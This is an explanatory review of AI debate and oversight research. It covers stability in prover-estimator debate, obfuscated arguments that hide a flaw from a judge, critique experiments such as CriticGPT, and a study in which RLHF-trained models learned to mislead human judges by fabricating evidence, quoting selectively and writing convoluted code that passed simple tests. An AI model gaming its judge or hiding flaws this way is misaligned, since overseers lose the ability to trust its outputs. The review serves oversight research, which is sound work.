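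Bob can say what he knows instead of guessing. He first gives the claim a probability of zero, so Alice gets nothing for her opening answer. After the split, he says that exactly one of the 12 statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. That agrees with his opening estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the first random draw either.

Alice now has to pick a statement, to which Bob has given a probability of 11/12. Her best option is to say that this is too low. If the statement is true, which happens 11 times in 12, she gains 1/12 of the stake. If it is the false one, she loses 11/12, so her average gain is exactly zero.

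Alice can obfuscate again by splitting the chosen statement into 12 more, but Bob then assigns each of those only a 1/144 chance of being false. She would gain from this only if she knew something about where the flaw is that Bob's probabilities leave out, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a correct argument. Suppose all 12 statements are true and Alice knows it. Bob says the claim is false and one of the 12 must be wrong. Alice picks a statement and correctly says its probability is too low, but Bob is off by only 1/12. If he repeats this at all five splits, his error on the leaf claim is $1/12^5$, or 1 in 248,832. The stakes have grown only 4,096-fold by then, so Alice ends up with about a sixtieth of what she would have earned if Bob had agreed with her from the start.

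The protocol therefore gives almost no reward for an argument of this kind, whether it is sound or obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this, writing that stability is required "only for usefulness, not safety", because Bob can beat a false argument however fragile it is.

### Stability

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause only small errors about its conclusion. More exactly, it is $\rho$-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within some distance of the truth, his probability for the conclusion is within $\rho$ times that distance.

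For example, suppose we count a drug as effective if more than half of the trials support it, and 8 out of 12 trials do. To overturn the conclusion, at least two of the eight supporting trials must be wrong. To cast doubt on the drug, a dishonest Bob does best to claim that, with probability $w$, two of the eight are wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each supporting trial is then wrong with probability $\frac{2}{8}w=\frac{w}{4}$. So if Bob understates the probability that each supporting trial is right by 5 percentage points, he can understate the probability of the conclusion by at most 20 points. This argument has $\rho=4$. If the drug needed support from all 12 trials and had it, $\rho$ would be 12.

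The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ so that Alice can collect the same amount whichever way Bob responds. Suppose Alice correctly says that the drug works, and Bob gives this a probability of 10%. She says that his number is too low and lists the trials. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the trials, the random draw shows that most of them support the drug, and Alice collects 0.9 of the stake, or 0.9/1,024. If he defends his 10% instead, he has to understate at least one trial by at least 0.9/4, or 22.5 percentage points. Alice picks that trial, where the stake is four times as high, and stands to collect 0.225/256, which equals 0.9/1,024.

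At each split, Bob's error can shrink by at most a factor of four, while the stake grows by the same factor. He therefore loses at least 0.9/1,024 at some point, but his lie saved him only 0.9/4,096 on the opening answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that fuzzy reasoning ought to be stable anyway. They point out that scientists who combine studies in a meta-analysis usually drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Stability is a fair requirement for a literature review, but it is much harder to meet for a proof or a program, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole thing.

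The arguments that caused trouble in 2020 were of this second kind. Barnes, whom Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank for probing the stability requirement, commented that the result should not change views on obfuscation much. The pull request example supports her view. Its $\rho$ is 2, the maximum for two subclaims. The theorem still applies, but after ten splits it guarantees a payoff of 1/2,048, half of Bob's chance of reaching the false leaf by guessing.

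### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem makes two promises. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in a $\rho$-stable argument, she has an honest strategy that earns at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If these conditions each hold for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, the guarantee covers all but $2\gamma$ of them.

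The second promise limits a dishonest Alice. For every strategy of hers there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a margin of error that we can choose. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, Alice can guarantee herself 1/4,096 by being honest. If she answers 10% of questions wrongly, Bob can limit her to 0.9/4,096 plus $\eta$. So $\eta$ has to be below 0.1/4,096, or 1/40,960, for lying to leave her worse off.

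A small $\eta$ is expensive, because Bob's size grows on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and size means the number of operations in Bob's circuit, some of which consult Alice. At $\eta=1/40{,}960$, the factor $1/\eta^2$ is about 1.7 billion. The factor $2^{3q}$ is there because Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers, so each additional subclaim multiplies the bound by about eight. For 12 trials it is about 69 billion. Adding a sixth split would divide Alice's guaranteed payoff by 4 and multiply the factor $1/\eta^2$ by 16.

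These numbers give a bound of about $3.5\times10^{22}$ operations times the length of the question, leaving out an unknown constant. The whole argument has only 248,832 leaf claims, so at this size a Bob who can assess a leaf claim would do far better to check them all. The theorem guarantees a saving only for much longer arguments with few subclaims per split. A trained Bob might need much less computation than the bound, but that would have to be shown by experiment, since the proof gives no reason to expect it.

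The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to build him either, so training has to find him. The procedure in the proof starts with arbitrary probabilities and searches for a test, within Alice's abilities, that can tell them from the true answers on average. It shifts the probabilities to defeat that test, then repeats until no such test remains. Each shift brings Bob closer to the truth, which limits both the number of shifts and the size of the final Bob. But nobody can run this procedure, because each shift requires knowing the true answers.

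Since Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. They prove that when Alice commits first and Bob responds, she answers correctly on nearly all questions at equilibrium. But this is an average over the training questions, so the winner of any single debate may still be wrong. Training also has to detect a reward difference of less than 1/4,096 in debates where the last round alone can change the reward by 1.

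### What the correction changed

The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version replaces the definition of stability on which that theorem depended. The old definition concerned Bob's probability for each subclaim, taken in order, given the answers drawn so far. If each of these probabilities was off by less than $\epsilon$, the conclusion had to be off by less than $\rho\epsilon$, with $\rho$ below 1. The theorem used $\rho=1/2$, so errors had to at least halve from the subclaims to the conclusion.

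The new definition considers Bob's overall probability for each subclaim instead. This matters if, for example, Bob says there is a 1% chance that all 12 trials are wrong, and that otherwise all of them are as reported. His probabilities for every supporting trial and for the conclusion are then all off by one point, so the error hasn't halved.

The old definition didn't cover this Bob. When the draw makes the first trial wrong, he gives the second a 100% chance of being wrong too, far above the permitted $\epsilon$. Alice can see and challenge this error, but it occurs in only 1% of draws. Bob can always make his errors coincide in this way, so under the new definition $\rho$ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims, and no such argument meets the old requirement of 1/2.

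The correction doesn't make the payoffs uniformly worse. In the 2025 version, the stakes grew by a factor of $8/\epsilon$ each round (80 for $\epsilon=0.1$), so the guaranteed payoff also shrank quickly with depth. The main loss is that the corrected version drops a second theorem, which was supposed to show that stable arguments are common. It stated that if every human judgement in an argument had enough independent supporting evidence, a majority vote over the evidence would make the argument stable. A vote with a wide margin still has a low $\rho$, as the drug example shows, but there is no longer a general method for turning a fragile argument into a stable one.

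*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post from August 2026, criticizes this majority vote. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a vote over 100 pieces almost never fails. But if all the pieces rely on the same fallible source, they are all wrong together, so the vote fails 1% of the time whether there are 100 pieces or ten billion. Checking the pieces one at a time won't reveal the correlation, because each is still wrong 1% of the time.

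Weaker correlation can also do damage. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two pieces, the average of the evidence can never be more precise than the average of 100 independent pieces. The post also uses the error rate and the correlation to bound how often the vote can fail. If each piece is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, the vote could fail up to about 2.3% of the time, however much evidence there is. As a partial remedy, the post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and distrusting votes where this bound is too high.

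The post's author says nobody who works on debate had checked it, but its basic example is easy to verify. The post's objection is to the 2025 preprint, however, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had removed the theorem by July. The new definition of stability already allows Bob to correlate his errors however he likes. The objection still applies to anyone who tries to make human verdicts reliable by collecting more of them.

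### The judge's verdict in the last round

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, but the protocol depends heavily on the judge. In our example, the verdict on the leaf claim carries a stake of 1, 4,096 times the stake on the opening answer.

Suppose the debate about the memory-ordering bug ends at the false claim "no other thread can see these two writes in the opposite order". Bob knows it is false and gives it a probability of zero. Alice says this is too low, the engineer accepts the claim, and Bob loses the full stake. Training on such verdicts teaches Bob to predict the engineer, because relying on his own knowledge of processors makes him lose when the engineer is wrong.

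Even rare random mistakes can undo the guarantee. In the earlier example, Bob gave the drug a probability of 10%. If he spreads his lie as thinly as stability allows, his error after five splits is 0.9/1,024, so he gives a true leaf claim a probability of about 99.91%. Alice profits only if the judge accepts true leaf claims more often than that. If the judge wrongly rejects one in 1,000, the acceptance rate is 99.9%, which is slightly below Bob's estimate, so Alice cannot profit.

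Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems that they hope future protocols will address.

### Drawing subclaims at random

Li and colleagues use simpler rules and get a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob then computes $\rho$ for her argument. If $\rho$ is above the limit, she loses at once. Otherwise, he draws a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that subclaim until the judge rules on a leaf claim.

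Bob finds the odds for the draw by solving a linear program, a standard optimization problem. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has total weight at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is $\rho$. In the drug example, each of the eight supporting trials gets a weight of 1/2 and the others get none. Any two supporting trials then have a total weight of 1, and $\rho$ is 4. Bob draws each of the eight with probability 1/8, so if at least two are wrong, he picks a wrong one at least a quarter of the time.

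This Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. With five splits, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer in each debate, so about 4,700 debates catch it with 99% probability. For our example, that is far below the bound for prover-estimator debate. The guarantee also holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so training doesn't have to keep Bob ahead of Alice.

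However, with up to 4,700 debates, the judge may have to check up to 4,700 leaf claims. If the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf claim in 1,000, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 4,700 debates about 99% of the time. A single loss then doesn't show that her answer is false, so the judge has to compare rates of loss. A false answer may lose only one debate in 1,024 on its merits, which is about as often as a true answer loses through the judge's mistakes.

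Proof systems in other settings get around limits like Li and colleagues' lower bound by using the inner structure of the computation. Li and colleagues write that doing this for human judgement would essentially mean having to "read the code" that implements it, which they consider implausible.

### Proofs from a single model

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether there should be a second debater at all. They doubt that we can count on the conditions debate needs, which are two equally capable models with an incentive to oppose each other, at least one of which tells the truth. They propose using an interactive proof instead, in which a single untrusted model, the prover, answers a verifier's questions until the verifier is convinced.

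A classic theorem shows that in an interactive proof, a single prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. But the theorem requires the whole computation to be explicit mathematics, so it fails once some steps consult an oracle such as a human judge. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can handle every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

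Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Roughly, their method works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a checksum of the record, a short string that depends on all the entries.
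3. It proves mathematically that the output follows from the record. This requires the verifier to see only a few entries.
4. The verifier puts those few questions to the human and compares the answers.

The checksum matters when later questions depend on earlier answers. Without it, the prover could wait to see which entries the verifier asked for, then pick whichever of many slightly different records made those entries look right.

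A false output here requires so many wrong entries that random checks will hit one, so nobody has to find a flaw. Chen and colleagues also give a version in which the verifier queries the oracle only once, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a function with a simple algebraic form. They show how to put a database in that form, but nobody has shown that human judgement has such a form.

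The paper's motivating example doesn't seem robust, though. In it, a model writes a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so one bad clause changes the verdict. The paper suggests adding redundancy to make the example robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But suppose the contract has 500 clauses and 100 people judge each one. A lie about one clause then requires about 50 wrong answers out of 50,000, or one in 1,000. The verifier needs about 1,000 checks to find one wrong answer, which is more than asking about each clause once.

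Asking several people does protect against occasional mistakes, but not against a danger that only a specialist in shipping law would notice.

The method also brings back the problem of length, because the prover has to carry out the entire human-checkable computation, as Alice does in doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues note that it needs an explicit circuit fixed at the start, while their own debaters build the argument as they go and expand only the parts they draw. They also show that robustness is a special case of low $\rho$, so both approaches exclude arguments that a single error can overturn.

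*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) connects the two approaches even more closely by showing that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient reduces to a single-prover argument with the same guarantees. Intuitively, a verifier that can run the opponent's strategy doesn't need a separate opponent. Li and colleagues' Bob only solves a linear program and draws at random, so ordinary software could replace him. A second model is useful when it can provide information that the judge can't compute, such as which line of the pull request contains the bug.

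## Experiments with human judges

The protocols in the previous section assume a judge who rules correctly on every leaf claim. Experiments with people test that assumption, but they rarely isolate one failure from the other. To measure the verifiable-flaw ceiling, an experimenter has to know of a real flaw in advance, make sure the judge hears a correct description of it, and record whether the judge believes it. Demonstrating obfuscation requires a debater who hides a flaw and a capable opponent who searches for it without finding it. None of the studies below fully meets either standard.

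### Physics debates between people

Barnes and Christiano used people in place of AI models. Debaters who knew some physics argued about mechanics problems in front of judges who didn't, which simulated the difference in knowledge between a strong model and its overseer. The problems were easy to get wrong. One was about how the water level changes when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt.

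The team first hired judges through the online platform Positly, but their verdicts were poor, apparently because they weren't paying attention or reasoned badly. The team then added an entrance test. To pass, a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one physics problem wrong. The physics problems were much easier than the ones in the debates. The test selected people who read carefully but didn't know the subject, so a wrong verdict was less likely to result from skimming the debate.

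Free-form exchanges didn't work, because the dishonest debater could dodge a criticism or pretend it was about something else. In a 2021 podcast interview, Barnes told Daniel Filan that closer reading wouldn't solve this. Someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to follow up. The debaters do know, so the team wrote rules that draw on their knowledge:

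- The debate is recursive, but both debaters state claims and can object to the other's. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.
- A debater who wants to choose the next topic pays a small part of their score. An honest debater who has spotted an error earns this back by exposing it. A dishonest debater who keeps attacking sound claims never does.
- A debater can question a saved copy of the opponent about an earlier statement. In debates between people, a teammate who has read only that far answers instead, and so can't bend the meaning to suit what came later.

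The iceberg problem led to the last rule. In one part of the argument, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and an air bubble inside it, and in another part used it to mean only the ice. A judge who saw only one part had no reason to object.

Uncertain claims also needed a scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure is closer to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore scored probabilities in a way that penalized confident mistakes heavily. With natural logarithms, for example, the average penalty is about 0.10 for saying 98% and 0.18 for saying 99.99%.

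These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but paying to choose the next topic only helps a debater who knows which claim is wrong.

### What the argument trees looked like

The debaters laid out their arguments as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the smaller questions below it are together meant to support its dishonest answer. The flaw is either at a step where the lower answers don't support the one above, or at a question where the dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one.

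To build such a tree, the dishonest debater keeps adding subclaims that are about 50% likely to be true if the main answer is wrong. Each subclaim also has to be substantial enough to be useful as a premise even if it is false. After many rounds, the debater is either defending a true claim or has collected enough false premises to derive the false answer easily.

Barnes and Christiano published three trees of this kind, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it.

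The researchers looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. One candidate was that an obfuscated argument doesn't follow the reasoning by which the debater reached the answer, but an honest debater who solved a problem by intuition also has to construct a separate argument for the judge. Another candidate was length, since obfuscated arguments have many steps that all have to hold. The honest arguments were long too, with about 30 nodes in less than half of each tree.

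In the honest trees, the two sides were also very close at the leaf claims. They disagreed most when one gave a probability of nearly 100% and the other gave 96%. A judge who is 97% sure of a true claim is closer to the dishonest debater's 96%, so the honest debater often needed a judge who was at least 99% sure. In another honest tree, about three icebergs, Barnes and Christiano expected the honest side to lose if the judge had to rule on one particular node. Fixing this would have required going back to account for all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

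This difficulty resembles the verifiable-flaw ceiling, because the judge hears a true statement and can't be sure enough of it. The physics debates therefore show signs of both failures. The honest side may lose such a debate because nobody could find the flaw in the opponent's argument or because the judge doubted a sound claim.

### How far the physics evidence goes

The evidence consists of a few argument trees and the impressions of the people who drew them. It includes no figures for how often an opponent failed to find the flaw or how long anyone searched. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, and that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She said, "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". She was still pessimistic, but did not think others should necessarily be convinced.

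The obvious check is to give the trees to other physicists, which the team had not done systematically. In the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes said she would be excited to see this done. She added that people may not be naturally good at building these arguments, even if AI models could be. If so, a study in which human experts found the flaws in arguments built by people would not settle whether they could find the flaws in a model's arguments.

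An early objection to this evidence was that the chosen problems are counterintuitive enough to confuse some people with physics doctorates. Someone who can solve such a problem one way often can't assess a different approach. A specialist might be able to refute the misleading trees after a few weeks of practice. The debaters also couldn't appeal to predictions and tests, which physicists use to settle many disputes.

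This is a good reason not to assume that obfuscation is equally easy in subjects both debaters know thoroughly. It is less reassuring about oversight in general, because developers most need help with questions at the edge of what their models can do, where the models may be in much the same position as the physics debaters. Rohin Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would arise in practice. He thought general techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it, but said he was very confused about how the two interact.

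A reader of the original post suggested that if the honest debater recognises that the opponent's argument is obfuscated, the two could debate that instead. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend in a debate. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messier than another without being able to break that feeling into steps for a judge.

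She made a similar point to Filan. An argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which approaches are reasonable. So the proposed debate may replace one failure with the other. The honest debater no longer has to find the false step and can correctly point out that the argument's structure is suspicious, but the judge may be unable to confirm it.

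### Help with finding flaws

Critique experiments test whether a model's comments help people find flaws, without a dishonest opponent. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues gave contractors a text and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some contractors also saw eight critiques by a model and could adopt any of them with a click. These contractors found about 50% more flaws than those without help.

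In an earlier trial, contractors listed an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They spent about 6.3 minutes on each summary both without help and with eight critiques.

People who see many objections may accept false ones, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. To check this, the researchers had some contractors write deliberately misleading summaries and note the flaw they had hidden, such as a subtle contradiction with the text or a missing important detail. Other contractors found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The contractors who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the other objections on the lists. They considered 73% of the unassisted objections and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so the extra objections were about as good as the rest.

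Even with help, contractors found the hidden flaw only about 45% of the time. When they missed it, the critic may not have mentioned it, or the contractor may have seen it mentioned and passed over it. In the formula $L(a-b)$, the 45% roughly measures the product of $L$, the chance that the critic points to the real flaw, and $a$, the chance that the judge then accepts it. Of the two, only a low $a$ would suggest a ceiling. Saunders and colleagues released both the critiques that contractors saw and the ones they adopted, so it should be possible to estimate $L$ and $a$ separately.

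Another of their experiments suggests that the critic was the weaker part at the time. They asked people to choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with the verdicts of a group of five. Human critiques improved the choices significantly, while the model's critiques made a small difference that could have been chance.

The task was also fairly easy for the judges. They could read the text, and evaluating a summary took them ten minutes at most. Most flaws in a summary are easy to confirm by looking at the right sentence, so the experiment was unlikely to reach the ceiling.

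McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used harder material, computer code written by ChatGPT. They trained a model of the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to review it. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder named "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path started with that name, and CriticGPT objected that a similarly named folder would pass the check. A reader can confirm this by noticing that "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

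For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were supposed to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in over 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs, and in 63% on ChatGPT's own errors.

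The inserted bugs had a known location and a short description, so the experiment could not have revealed obfuscation. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate bugs that are spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

The critique-discrimination gap comes closest to measuring how much of the critic's knowledge fails to reach the verdict. Saunders and colleagues measured it by having a model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In one test, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model critiqued each answer, a judge decided whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they kept the answer that came out better. The gap is positive if choosing by the model's own ratings gives better answers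 than choosing by the critiques.

They did this for summaries, with people as judges, and for four artificial tasks on which a program checked the critiques without error.

| Task | What the critique has to name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize one aspect of a text | Any flaw, in ordinary language | Positive, and about the same for small and large models |
| Make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false (3-SAT) | A clause of the formula that isn't satisfied | Positive |
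| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Answer questions about a passage | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |
| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative, according to the paper's appendix |

Whoever checks the critiques throws out the false ones, so the critique method benefits from somebody else's knowledge, whereas nobody corrects the model's own rating. The negative gaps therefore don't mean that the model could explain more than it knew.

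The result for logical formulas helps tell the two failures apart because the program that judged those critiques made no mistakes, so the judge can't have caused the gap. The model must sometimes have correctly rated an answer as bad without being able to name a clause that failed, as happens with an obfuscated argument. But here nobody was hiding anything, and a computer can quickly find the failed clause by checking each one.

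For summaries, people judged the critiques, so the gap has more possible causes. The model may have failed to describe a flaw, or the judge may have rejected a correct description. OpenAI's summary of the study for a wider audience, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes these flaws as problems that models "can't or don't articulate". Showing the judge eight critiques of each answer narrowed the gap but didn't seem to close it.

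Saunders and colleagues also tested the simplest form of debate, in which the verdict rests on a single critique. They took pairs of honest and misleading summaries and measured how often each of two scores picked out the honest one. The first score was the model's direct rating of whether a summary had flaws. The second was the model's rating of its own best critique of the summary, which predicted whether a person would find that critique helpful. The second score became more accurate when the best critique was chosen from a larger number, but it never matched the direct rating and seemed to level off. They concluded that a simple two-step debate would probably work less well for summaries than training on people's direct judgements of the answers.

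No person judged the critiques in this test, so it can't show whether people would have recognised the important ones. The result may also reflect what the model had learned to call helpful. In one of the published samples, the summary explains why the US politician Mike Pompeo wanted a narrower view of human rights. All five critiques are about the spelling of "principals", and labelers marked the three that proposed "principles" as helpful. An honest summary can also contain a spelling mistake, so a high score for such a critique doesn't help identify the misleading summary. Saunders and colleagues suggest instead training a model to predict how severe a flaw is.

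The paper acknowledges that its whole approach assumes a model can put its reasons into words. The approach doesn't help when a model knows an output is bad but can't explain why, which the paper says may be a core difficulty in aligning AI systems. Even after much effort, more or better critiques might leave a large gap between what a model knows and what it can explain.

### Telling true critiques from false ones

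Critique is supposed to work because judging an objection is easier than judging the whole answer. Saunders and colleagues found little sign of this in how often two labelers agreed, which was about 75% of the time whether they were comparing critiques or answers. Some of the disagreement over critiques may be about which of two valid objections matters more, but one would still expect higher agreement if checking a critique were much easier than judging an answer.

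In the test with hidden flaws, the researchers could tell good critiques from misleading ones by asking the person who had written the flaw. In ordinary use there is no such person to ask, and the researchers concede that good and misleading critiques may look alike.

McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs for a similar reason. They expected that raters might struggle to check a critique's obscure claims and might not notice what it had missed, so they showed raters a description of a known bug before asking them to compare critiques. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had this description. In automated tests, critics trained only on comparisons without inserted bugs did much worse, and the researchers suspected that the lower agreement was the cause.

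This would be expected if raters often can't verify a critique by themselves, though differences of taste could also lower agreement. But the known bug works like an answer key, letting the rater recognise a correct critique without the knowledge to confirm it. The ratings therefore measure how well CriticGPT finds bugs, but they are little evidence of how well an uninformed judge would recognise a true report. Developers who want to supervise a model on problems nobody has solved won't have an answer key. They can insert bugs of kinds that people understand, but then the critic won't be trained on other kinds.

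The human reviewers' own difficulties support the same conclusion. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why reviewers caught fewer bugs than the models: the reviewers made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A critic can make up for short reviews by suggesting more comments. But a reviewer who doesn't know the library may also be unable to tell whether a comment about it is true.

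CriticGPT's comments needed checking because it reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and nobody knew which balance between the two would be best for training.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested whether people could weed out CriticGPT's false bug reports. Reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments, and they often deleted some. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, so the reviewers could tell true reports from false ones to some extent. Their reviews still contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of reviewers who had no draft. The comparison used bugs that a contractor had already caught during ordinary rating, which means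 people could recognise them. The test therefore could not show what reviewers would do with a true report that they could not verify.

In one of the study's experiments, uninformed judges did assess CriticGPT's claims. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

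The comparison favours CriticGPT, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged as faulty. There was also no answer key, so some reviewers may have accepted an invented problem. In the other 76% of cases, the critique may have been false, trivial, or true but unconvincing. Only the true but unconvincing critiques would be evidence of the ceiling, and the figures don't show how many there were.

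*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied how the form of an AI assistant's help affects people checking facts in AI outputs. The help made people more accurate overall, but they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

The assistant's verdict can raise both $a$ and $b$ in the formula, because it persuades people whether it is right or wrong. Evidence can raise $a$ without raising $b$, which favours critics that supply something checkable, such as a quotation or a failing test. Evidence probably helps most with facts that a person can look up, and less in cases like the memory-ordering example, where the engineer already has the relevant specification but still can't tell what follows from it.

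Neither this study nor *Confirmation bias* (2025) includes a second model that argues the other side with a hidden flaw, so neither could have revealed an obfuscated argument. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, people did online research on long answers by GPT-4, and half of the design tested whether GPT-4's own guidance helped them evaluate its claims. Both studies are relevant to the judge's side of the problem.

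In a very small study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026), four people rated a scientific paper on the basis of one critique by an AI system. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study raises the possibility that the shared critique anchored the ratings, pulling them towards a common value. With one paper and four raters, this could easily be chance. If the effect is real, a developer who shows the same critique to many judges can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

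### Training against an unaided judge

In the experiments so far, nobody trained the model under review to get past the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewarding this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on people's ratings. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies the reward.

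The researchers trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. People judged whether 250 outputs for each task were correct, before and after training. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They could run the programs on their own inputs, but they had no critic to help them.

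After training, the share of outputs that people approved of rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. People also became worse at judging the outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
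| Passage questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people's final answers were less accurate than random guessing. This is judge hacking, where a model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors while its accuracy stalls or falls. Nobody told the models to deceive, but after training they made up more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively, and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

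The flawed reward probably caused the decline. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Laziness doesn't explain the decline, because people used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 seconds to 558.

The programming result comes partly from the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of code to train on, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. They had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to pass those too. The results on passage questions are stronger evidence because those rewards came from models trained on human judgements.

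Even so, the incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic after training, which made them harder to read. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test a person tried. The one written after training passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but passed every test the person wrote.

Such code is obfuscated in the everyday sense, but it isn't an obfuscated argument. The model didn't split a claim into parts, and nobody tested whether another model could find the bug. The study also doesn't establish a verifiable-flaw ceiling, since no critic told the judges what was wrong. The judges could probably have confirmed many of the flaws if a critic had, for example, pointed out that a quotation wasn't in the passage, or supplied an input on which the program failed, along with the correct output.

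McAleese and colleagues did not test whether such help would prevent judge hacking during training. They considered training models on ratings made with and without a critic and comparing the code the models write, which would be the direct test, but judged it too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They also warned that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which training could then exploit.

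## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker AI judges

Experiments with people are slow, and training a model through debate would take far more verdicts than people could give. Many researchers therefore use a weaker language model in place of the human judge while stronger models argue. They choose tasks with known answers, such as programming problems that come with tests, and hide the answers from the judge. They can then measure how often the judge was right and whether training against the judge produced better work or only more convincing work.

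This design makes it hard to tell the verifiable-flaw ceiling from obfuscation. An answer key shows that an answer is wrong, but not which step is wrong or whether the critic found it.

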